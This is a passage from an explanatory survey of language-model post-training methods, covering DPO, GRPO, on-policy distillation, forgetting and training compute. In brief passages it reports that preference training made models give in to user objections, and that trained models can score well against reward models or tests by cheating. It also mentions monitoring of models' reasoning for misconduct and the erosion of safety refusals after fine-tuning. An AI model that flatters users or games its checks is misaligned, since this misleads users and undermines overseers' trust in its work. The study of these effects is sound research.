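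The DPO data contained no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one user turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those, the user was usually right. But Qwen3 32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. The rate rose to 35% when Blank and colleagues trained only on pairs from these two models, and fell to 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected labels.

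The DPO derivation suggests that if one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log ratio of the first model's probability for a response to the second's. Anything the first model does more often than the second earns a higher reward, including things that appear in none of the pairs. Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 student models on responses from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

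Filtering out up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs did not help. The behaviour remained, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Drawing the responses from a large, mixed pool of models worked better, and the behaviour increased less than half as much. The study covers only models with 7 to 8 billion weights and one kind of test, so the effect may differ in larger models.

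SFT on the chosen responses alone caused less than half of the increase, so most of it comes from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Six other preference losses raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

### Does the choice of loss matter?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to DPO, usually testing each one on different models and data. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) implements 51 post-training algorithms in one codebase, with the same data handling, optimiser and tests. It tests about two dozen of them in roughly 240 training runs. The main comparison covers eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. A second experiment compares DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion weights, with five runs each.

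All the training used school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| RL | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model, averages log-probabilities over the length of the response and requires a minimum margin. It was the worst of these methods for models of up to 3 billion weights and the best at 7 billion. SFT was the best of the three non-RL methods at 1.5 and 3 billion weights but the worst of them at 7 billion. Li concludes that tests on small models do not predict which method will work best on larger ones.

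Much of this reversal comes from formatting, because an answer counts only if it appears in exactly the right form. This also explains the odd dip at 3 billion weights. The untrained 3B model scores 10.7% under this rule, but 62.9% with a more flexible way of finding the answer. At 7 billion, the flexible method lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises SFT's by 3.9, which leaves SimPO barely ahead, at about 80.9% to 80.3%.

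The 7B results have other weaknesses. A bug made repeated runs identical, and after fixing it, Li reran the experiments only at 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, although this made little difference at 3 billion.

In the second experiment, none of the 19 variants was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li estimates the usual effect of the loss function at about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size and about 10 for the broad type of training.

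The data don't support a figure as precise as 1 point. The best variant beat DPO by 4.1 points and still failed the significance test, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller gains. SimPO may also have had unsuitable settings. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a required margin of 0.5, it keeps training on a pair at nearly full strength until each token of the chosen response is, on average, about 150 times as likely as each token of the rejected one. DPO gives a pair less weight as the model learns it, but SimPO hardly does so at these settings.

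In the table, SFT beat DPO at 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but the two methods trained on different data, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict delta learning. SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, while DPO used pairs of the model's own attempts. The experiments on Llama and Olmo 3 are a better test of what the contrast adds, because they used the same chosen responses for both methods.

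Differences between methods almost disappeared outside the training task. At 1.5 billion weights, the five methods in the table's later comparison were up to 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, the training task, but 0.54 points apart on a harder mathematics test and at most about half a point on general reasoning. The best method on GSM8K at that size was RL, in which the model writes new solutions throughout training. At 0.5 billion weights, RL had no such advantage. Li attributes this to RL needing a model that can already produce enough correct solutions to learn from.

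## What changes when the model writes the text it is trained on?

SFT and DPO usually train on data that developers prepare in advance. In RL, the model writes the text it trains on during training. Researchers call this text on-policy, because "policy" is the RL term for the probabilities with which a model chooses its next token. Text written by people or another model is off-policy.

RL adds two operations before the usual training step. First, the program samples several responses to each prompt in a batch, drawing every token at random from the model's predicted probabilities. A scorer then gives each finished response a numerical score. The program turns these scores into token weights and updates the model, with the same masking as in SFT, then samples new responses from the updated model.

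### The policy gradient

The scorer may be a program that only reports pass or fail, so backpropagation can't run through it. RL needs another way to work out how a change in the model would change the average score. For one prompt $x$, that average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

where the sum runs over every possible response $y$, and $r(x,y)$ is the response's score. Only the probabilities depend on the model. The gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\pi\nabla\log\pi$ can replace $\nabla\pi$:

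$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. It is an average over the model's own responses, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which means that each sampled response contributes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,r(x,y)\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

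This is the weighted token loss again, with every token weighted by its response's score. If good responses score 1 and bad ones score 0, it is SFT on the good responses.

Raw scores make a noisy guide, though. If a typical response to some prompt scores 0.8, one that scores 0.7 still gets a positive weight. RL programs therefore subtract a baseline $b$, usually an estimate of the average score for that prompt, so that below-average responses get negative weights. The average gradient stays the same, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and their total has no gradient:

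$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0$$

With on-policy text, negative weights don't change the average direction of learning, because raising the probability of good responses already lowers that of the others. They do improve the estimate of that direction from a small sample. This somewhat qualifies Lambert's view that negative weights are a major difference between RL and SFT.

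### From PPO to GRPO

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the early pattern for post-training in 2022. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the recipe as SFT, then a reward model, then RL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the score, and its prediction serves as the baseline. The advantage, $A$, is the actual score minus this baseline.

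PPO also limits how far one batch of responses can push the model. Sampling is slow, so developers often make several updates from the same batch, and after the first update the text is slightly out of date. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling time, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

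If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than 20% if its advantage is negative. On the first update the ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but removes the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average score as the baseline. The advantage of response $i$ is

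$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Every token in the response gets this same weight.

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets a weight of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. If three of the four answers were right, each right answer would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. These figures use the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it, dividing by the number of answers. Software that divides by one less than that number gives weights of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first case.

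If all four scores are equal, every response matches the mean and every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, whether the answers were all right or all wrong. This happens often on hard problems, where, as *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) points out, most responses score zero. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all four attempts 81% of the time, but all 64 attempts only 4% of the time. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than earlier methods.

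The textbook also discusses a bias from dividing by the standard deviation. When only one answer in 64 is right, that answer gets a weight of 7.9, compared with 1 for each right answer when half are right. Without the division, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.5. Some developers drop the division for this reason, but then rare successes on hard problems, which may be the most useful examples, get less weight.

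The original GRPO loss also averages over the tokens in each response, so a model can reduce the penalty per token for a wrong answer by making the answer longer.

### Where the scores come from

The update is the same whatever produces the scores, but the source of the scores determines what the model learns to do. RL usually incorporates human preferences through a reward model. If the language model is trained too heavily to maximize the reward model's score, it may learn to write responses that score well but aren't good.

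Automatic checks compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. Many developers leave out the KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point, because these checks measure the result directly. Lambert agrees with that reasoning, though DeepSeek kept a version of the penalty for its reasoning model R1. An output can still pass a check without doing what the developer wants, for instance when a program passes the tests by cheating.

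A language model can also act as the judge. For its model MiMo-V2-Flash, the Chinese company Xiaomi used a judge with detailed written criteria to score helpfulness and safety (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). For mathematics and similar subjects, it combined a judge with programmed checks. For web pages, it recorded the finished page in use and had a vision model score the recording.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system with no conventional reward model. DeepSeek uses rules or tests where an answer is easy to check. For other tasks, the model being trained scores responses against written criteria, and RL improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations. However, a blind spot in the model could affect both the responses and their scores.

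### Why on-policy text leads to smaller changes

In SFT, the model learns to continue an expert's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes it has already made. On-policy training covers this case because the model wrote the text before each prediction.

Training a model on text it writes itself also tends to keep more of what it already does. In the earlier example, the model continues "The sky is" with "blue" (probability 0.665), "grey" (0.245) or "green" (0.090). If "blue" and "grey" are both acceptable and "green" is not, SFT on an example with "grey" pushes the probability of "grey" towards 1 and lowers the probability of "blue", even though "blue" was also fine. With a scorer that accepts both words, training does not favour "grey" over "blue". The smallest change that meets the scorer's criterion removes "green" and keeps the other two in proportion, at 0.73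 and 0.27. The KL divergence from the original model is then 0.09, compared with 1.41 if the model always outputs "grey".

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that under idealised conditions the policy gradient leads to the acceptable solution closest to the starting model. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet these conditions. In the example, the model samples "blue" more often than "grey", so a real gradient step would raise "blue" more and their proportions would drift.

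Real demonstrations contain many arbitrary choices like the one between "blue" and "grey". *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that SFT can damage earlier learning even when every demonstration is correct, because training also fits the style of the new examples.

### Does RL forget less?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs used scores of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks. The skills these benchmarks tested included general knowledge, coding and following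 instructions.

With RL, scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved on the new task. With SFT they fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small improvement on the new task came with a large drop on the older benchmarks. A robot-control model showed the same pattern when researchers trained it to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

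To look for the cause, they built a much smaller experiment in which a network had to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so there were many correct ways to answer. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and they measured how much of that it forgot. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL, while the size of the weight changes accounted for 34%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

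Two further tests suggest that the choice of text matters more than the choice of algorithm. A model trained with SFT on correct digit labels chosen to minimize KL divergence forgot even less than one trained with RL. SFT on text from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether RL's advantage comes from its negative weights. On the chemistry task, they compared two on-policy methods, GRPO and a version that trains only on the model's correct answers, with two off-policy methods, SFT and SimPO, which makes incorrect answers from another model less likely. The on-policy methods caused little forgetting, and less than the off-policy methods, with or without negative weights.

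*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with larger models. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
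| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that uses the policy gradient without a baseline, also forgot little but learned much less. REINFORCE raised Llama's score on the arithmetic puzzles by only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO. This fits the derivation above, in which the baseline reduces noise without changing the gradient's average direction.

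The model can train on text from a slightly older version of itself and still forget little. When Chen and colleagues sampled correct answers once from the starting model and used them for SFT, the model forgot a lot. When they sampled new answers at the start of each epoch, it forgot little or nothing and still matched the gains of ordinary SFT.

### Later replies

Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) that much of the reported forgetting comes from poorly chosen settings. Researchers often pick the learning rate and batch size that give the best score on the new task. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on older tasks. Joshi and colleagues also revisited Chen and colleagues' worst case, Llama 3.1 8B learning general knowledge.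 With different settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain with almost no loss on other tasks.

Their main comparison was with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that learns from the same demonstrations as SFT. In SDFT, the model writes a response, and the target probabilities come from a slowly updated copy of the model whose prompt includes the demonstration. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of gain and retention.

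| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SDFT, the on-policy method, and SFT perform about equally on the first two tasks, but SDFT does better on the bar exam. If scores on older tasks may drop by at most 3 points, SDFT gains 18.5 points on the exam and SFT only 7.3. SDFT also worked well over a wider range of learning rates, although it too could cause severe forgetting at the wrong ones.

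These results show that learning without much forgetting doesn't require on-policy text. They don't fully explain away *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size and still found a gap. On-policy training seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, by an amount that depends on the task and the demonstrations. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, SFT on text from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose own writing was presumably closer to the demonstrations. On one difficult science test, the Qwen3 model did better after SFT than the RL models.

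Changing how much each token counts in the loss can also help. InfoSFT gives very unlikely tokens little weight. On a science task, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that it gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than ordinary SFT.

The role of KL divergence is less certain. Chen and colleagues found that it was not always linked to forgetting in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports that an RL model moved further from the base model in KL divergence than an SFT model did, yet kept more of its earlier skills. The RL model also kept about 68% of the attention components that the base model used for the task, compared with 52% for the SFT model. These results don't directly conflict with *RL's Razor*, which measured KL on the new task rather than the older ones. The RL run also started from the SFT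 model, so it tested adding RL after SFT.

Some of the apparent forgetting may be a failure to use knowledge the model still has. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the drops in score were on tests where the model has to write something, such as code, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. The larger drops included those on tests of refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to bypass safety training, so teaching a model an unrelated skill can weaken its alignment.

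### Learning from several specialists

RL on one subject can interfere with a model's performance on another. In 2026 several developers began to train a separate specialist model for each subject and then combine the specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher.

Xiaomi used this method for MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026. Its developers first gave the model general SFT, then used RL to train specialists in areas such as coding, search, mathematics and safety. In the last stage, the student writes a response to each prompt, and the specialist for that subject reads it. The specialist writes nothing. At each position it supplies the probability it would have given to the student's token, and the token's weight is

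$$w_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose a teacher gives "blue", "grey" and "green" probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If the student writes "grey", to which it gave a probability of 0.245, the weight is ln(0.7/0.245), or 1.05. If it writes "blue", the weight is −1.20. Once the two models agree, all the weights are zero. Averaging the weighted updates over the student's own text gives the policy gradient for reducing the KL divergence between student and teacher. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO, since it only replaces the advantage.

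On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own text, as RL does, but takes the targets from another model's predictions, as SFT on a teacher's answers does. It can also identify which part of a response went wrong, whereas GRPO gives every token in the response the same weight.

| Method | Who writes the response | Token weight |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | 1 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | The model | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
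| GRPO | The model | One number for the whole response, from its score |
| On-policy distillation | The model | A different number for each token, from the teacher |

Training a student only to match its teachers does little to make it surpass them, so Xiaomi by default adds a multiple of the GRPO advantage to each token's weight. The student beat the best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks. The table shows five of the 12.

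| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The last two rows don't support the claim in Xiaomi's report that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance across all domains. On web research, the student closed less than a third of the gap to its teacher. In creative writing, the best "teacher" was a copy of the student, and the score still fell. The published comparison includes no safety benchmark, so it doesn't show how well the student learned the safety specialist's behaviour.

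For its previous model, V3.2, DeepSeek combined the specialists by SFT on their text, followed by RL on mixed subjects. For V4, it replaced the mixed RL with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), V4's training compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not only for the token the student wrote. This takes more computation but gives a less noisy signal. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a compromise that uses the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and treats all the others as a single token.

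Lambert and Timbers think the approach spread partly because separate teams can train specialists in parallel. By November 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) listed OpenAI's latest GPT models among the models built with it. Other developers still combine specialists off-policy. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, on its specialists' written solutions through SFT, followed by a final round of RL.

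## What does each stage cost, and how long does it run?

On-policy training uses compute twice for each response, first to generate it and then to train on it. Counting arithmetic operations gives a good first estimate of how much compute the generation step adds.

### Six operations per parameter per token

In the forward pass, each parameter (one of the network's weights) multiplies a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per token. The backward pass needs twice as many, two for the error signal that goes to the layer below and two for the parameter's own gradient. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $T$ tokens therefore takes about

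$$C \approx 6NT$$

operations. Reading or generating text without learning from it needs only the forward pass, or about $2NT$. Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *MSFT*, use both formulas, which come from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. For the pre-training of Olmo 3 32B, the result is 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations.

The formula leaves out AdamW's arithmetic, which is negligible because it happens only once per step, and each step processes millions of tokens. It also leaves out attention, which matters more because its computation per token grows with the number of earlier tokens. When Ai2 lengthened the training sequences of Olmo 3 7B from 8,192 tokens to 65,536, the speed of each chip fell from 8,500 tokens per second to 4,000, probably partly because of attention.

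SFT follows the same rule as pre-training. The loss mask saves almost nothing, because masked tokens still go through both passes.

DPO trains on two responses for each prompt, and the reference model also processes both. If each response has $L$ tokens, training takes $6N \times 2L$ FLOPs and the reference model takes another $2N \times 2L$. Since the reference model is frozen, a developer who trains for several epochs can store its log-probabilities during the first and reuse them in the rest.

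In RL, each token of a response takes $2N$ FLOPs to generate and $6N$ to train on, plus another $2N$ if a KL penalty requires a reference model. Scoring takes almost no compute when a program compares two numbers, but a lot when a large language model writes out its judgement. The table leaves out prompts and scoring and assumes that all the models are the same size.

| Training on responses of $L$ tokens | Operations per parameter |
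|---|---|
| SFT, one response | $6L$ |
| DPO, one pair | $16L$ |
| On-policy distillation, one response | $10L$ |
| GRPO, a group of eight, no KL penalty | $64L$ |
| GRPO, a group of eight, with KL penalty | $80L$ |

Hard problems increase the compute RL needs. In the earlier example, where a model fails all four attempts 81% of the time, it has to generate about 5.4 groups of attempts for each group it can learn from. Even if the program skips the update for the other groups, generation takes $10.8N$ FLOPs per useful token, more than the $6N$ for the update.

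Operations are also slower in RL, because chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory while the model generates text one token at a time. In training, one fetch serves thousands of tokens. To convert operations into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026) of the research group Epoch AI assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips reach 15–35% of their maximum speed in pre-training and SFT but only 5–20% in RL. Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1–10%. With either range, the same number of operations typically takes at least twice as long in RL.

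### Olmo 3 in steps, days and GPU-hours

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 32B on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU) made by Nvidia. The settings for the three stages that produced the base model were as follows:

| | Pre-training | Midtraining | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5.5 trillion | 100 billion, in each of two runs | 100 billion |
| Sequences per batch | 1,024 | 512 | 128 |
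| Tokens per sequence | 8,192 | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| Tokens per batch | 8.4 million | 4.2 million | 8.4 million |
| Steps | 656,000 | 23,800 per run | 11,900 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.000207 | 0.000207 |
| Final learning rate | 0.000062 | 0 | 0 |

The learning rate more than tripled between the end of pre-training and the start of midtraining, then fell to zero. Ai2 ran midtraining twice, with the same data in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights.

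A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Pre-training took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on all 1,024, for a total of 977,000 GPU-hours. The next table also includes GPU-hours for the later stages. Where the reported time includes evaluation or covers several jobs, the figure is an upper limit.

| Stage | Time and GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.5 days on 512, then 35 days on 1,024 | 977,000 |
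| Midtraining | 1.5 days, two runs on 512 each | up to 37,000 |
| Long documents | 1 day on 1,024 | up to 25,000 |
| SFT | 36 hours, four runs on 256 each | 37,000 |
| DPO | 18 hours for a set of runs on 64 each | up to 1,200 per run |
| RL, extension | 21 days on 224 | 113,000 |

At the chips' theoretical maximum speed, the 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations of pre-training would have taken about 297,000 GPU-hours. No large run gets near that speed. Ettinger and colleagues report about 41% of the maximum, or 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU, and at that rate pre-training would have taken 779,000 GPU-hours. Crashes, restarts and periods of slower running account for the other 198,000 GPU-hours, which is more than the four SFT runs and the RL extension combined.

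The DPO runs needed few GPUs but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The first round of RL took about five days, including at least one lost to similar problems. Ai2 released the model and then continued its best RL run for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1 Think. That extension used about 12% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, and three times as many as the four SFT runs. Ettinger and colleagues had by then made their RL software about four times as fast. At the old speed, the extension would have taken around twelve weeks.

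Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the model at $2.75 million. This figure is 56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, so it includes the whole cluster even during the first 9.5 days, when pre-training used only half of it. It leaves out the RL extension, which would add about $226,000 at the same rate, and the work of developing the recipe, which Ai2 did on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

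Preparing the text was cheap by comparison. The first round of filtering, which cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion, cost about $11,300 in rented computing.

### Why sweeps and evaluation matter more after pre-training

Post-training took nine of the 56 days, or 16%. Much of that time went on finding good settings and testing the results.

Repeating a 44-day pre-training run to try another learning rate is impractical, so developers have to base most choices on experiments with smaller models. Post-training runs are short enough to repeat at full size. Ai2 ran SFT at four learning rates in parallel, which used about 37,000 GPU-hours instead of the 9,200 needed for a single run. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they have to search for good settings again for each base model because the theory of post-training, and of RL in particular, is less developed than that of pre-training.

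Evaluation takes additional computation, and the amount depends on the tests and hardly at all on the length of training. If a developer tests a reasoning model on ten benchmarks of 500 questions, with 16 answers per question and 10,000 tokens per answer, the model generates 800 million tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes more than a third as many operations as the entire SFT stage of OLMo 2 7B, but less than 0.01% as many as its pre-training. The developer also has to repeat the tests for every candidate model. After the 36 hours of SFT for Olmo 3 32B, Ai2 spent about 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints.

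### Earlier models spent far less on post-training

SFT and RL for InstructGPT together took 1.8% as much computing as pre-training its base model, GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the figures as 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT, 60 for RL and 3,640 for pre-training. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. OpenAI found that RLHF did more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. It concluded that, at least for the kinds of request its customers made, aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones.

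Koh and colleagues' method for avoiding overfitting requires extra SFT runs. They estimated the operations in each stage of OLMo 2 to show that SFT uses little enough compute for developers to do more of it. The table gives their estimates in units of 10²¹ operations.

| Stage | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 164 | 390 | 1,160 |
| Midtraining | 6.30 | 46.8 | 104 |
| SFT | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.124 |
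| DPO | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.128 |
| RL, generation and reference model | 0.763 | 1.42 | 3.49 |
| RL, updates | 0.072 | 0.133 | 0.327 |
| Post-training as a share of the total | 0.52% | 0.37% | 0.32% |

SFT comes to only about 0.01% of the total because it uses so little text. OLMo 2 7B was pre-trained on 3.9 trillion tokens. Its SFT data had 939,334 conversations, or roughly 700 million tokens over two epochs at about 376 tokens each, the length implied by the estimate. Other open models make two to four passes through their SFT data, so the number of epochs doesn't change SFT's share much.

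However, the estimates for the later stages are too low. The DPO formula includes training on both responses but omits the reference model. Adding it would raise the 32B figure by a third, from 0.128 to about 0.17.

The RL estimates have two larger problems. The published formulas give results about 1.5 times those in the table. The formula for updates counts only one sequence per update, although each update covers 32 responses for the two smaller models and 16 for the largest. If the 32B model trained once on each of its 10 million responses, and every prompt and response together filled the 4,096-token limit, the updates would take about 7.9 × 10²¹ operations. Generation and the reference model would take another 5.2 × 10²¹.

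With these corrections, post-training makes up about 1% of the total compute for the 32B model and 2.7% for the 7B model, whose RL method also trains a critic. These are probably overestimates, since most responses stop well before the length limit. Post-training for OLMo 2 therefore still took very little compute. Most of it went to RL, where the updates used at least as much as generation did.

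A year later, a single SFT run for Olmo 3 32B used about 1% as many GPU-hours as pre-training. That share is nearly a hundred times what Koh and colleagues found for OLMo 2, though they counted operations, which is a slightly different measure. Most of the difference probably comes from Olmo 3's SFT examples, which contain long written reasoning.

### The balance at Anthropic and OpenAI

At the largest companies, RL now seems to use far more computing than pre-training. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, has estimated how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. Lambert showed a chart of the estimate in a November 2026 talk, having found it through the news site OfficeChai.

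| Share of combined computing | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training and RL | 5% | 55% |
| Everything else, including serving customers | 28% | 38% |

These are analysts' estimates, and the figures for the later quarters are projections. Neither company publishes such a breakdown, but Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public allows a partial check. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and at least 66% of it went to training, research and internal use. SemiAnalysis's two training categories add up to 62% for late 2026, which is close. The filing doesn't separate pre-training from RL, so we can't use it to check the estimated split between them.

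The amount of computing used for pre-training can grow even as its share of the total falls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025. If the shares in the table held for OpenAI alone, 7% of the 2025 total would be nearly twice as much computing as 67% of the 2023 total.

Part of the shift comes from using one base model many times. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its models improved through post-training alone. The company paid for that pre-training once and for RL with each new model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in October 2025, cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But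 other companies, particularly Google, were still getting large gains from bigger pre-training runs.

RL has also become more expensive because the tasks are longer. Lambert shows Microsoft data on a million responses that the company's models wrote during one day of RL. The table gives the median time for some task types. A turn is one message or action by the model.

| Task | Median time | Turns |
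|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

For comparison, a pre-training step for Olmo 3 32B takes only about four seconds on 1,024 GPUs. Lambert thinks the longest tasks probably run to millions of tokens per response. Generating and training on a single million-token response takes $8N$ million operations, about 3,500 times as many as one pass through an average OLMo 2 SFT conversation. Long responses also fill the chips' memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token, so the chips can process fewer responses at a time.

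Using language models to grade responses takes additional compute, and so does monitoring. OpenAI runs other models to check its models' written reasoning for misconduct. In August 2026, it estimated that this takes about 20% as much compute as generating the monitored text. This is one of the few uses of compute in RL that are specifically for safety.

Most of the other spending seems to go towards abilities. The models that OpenAI built on GPT-4o were mainly known for better reasoning, and the longest of Microsoft's tasks are programming and research. A company could use more than half of its computing for post-training and very little of that for alignment. Training for abilities is also hard to separate from training for alignment, because a software task can reward both writing a working program and following the user's instructions.

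### Most research computing goes on experiments

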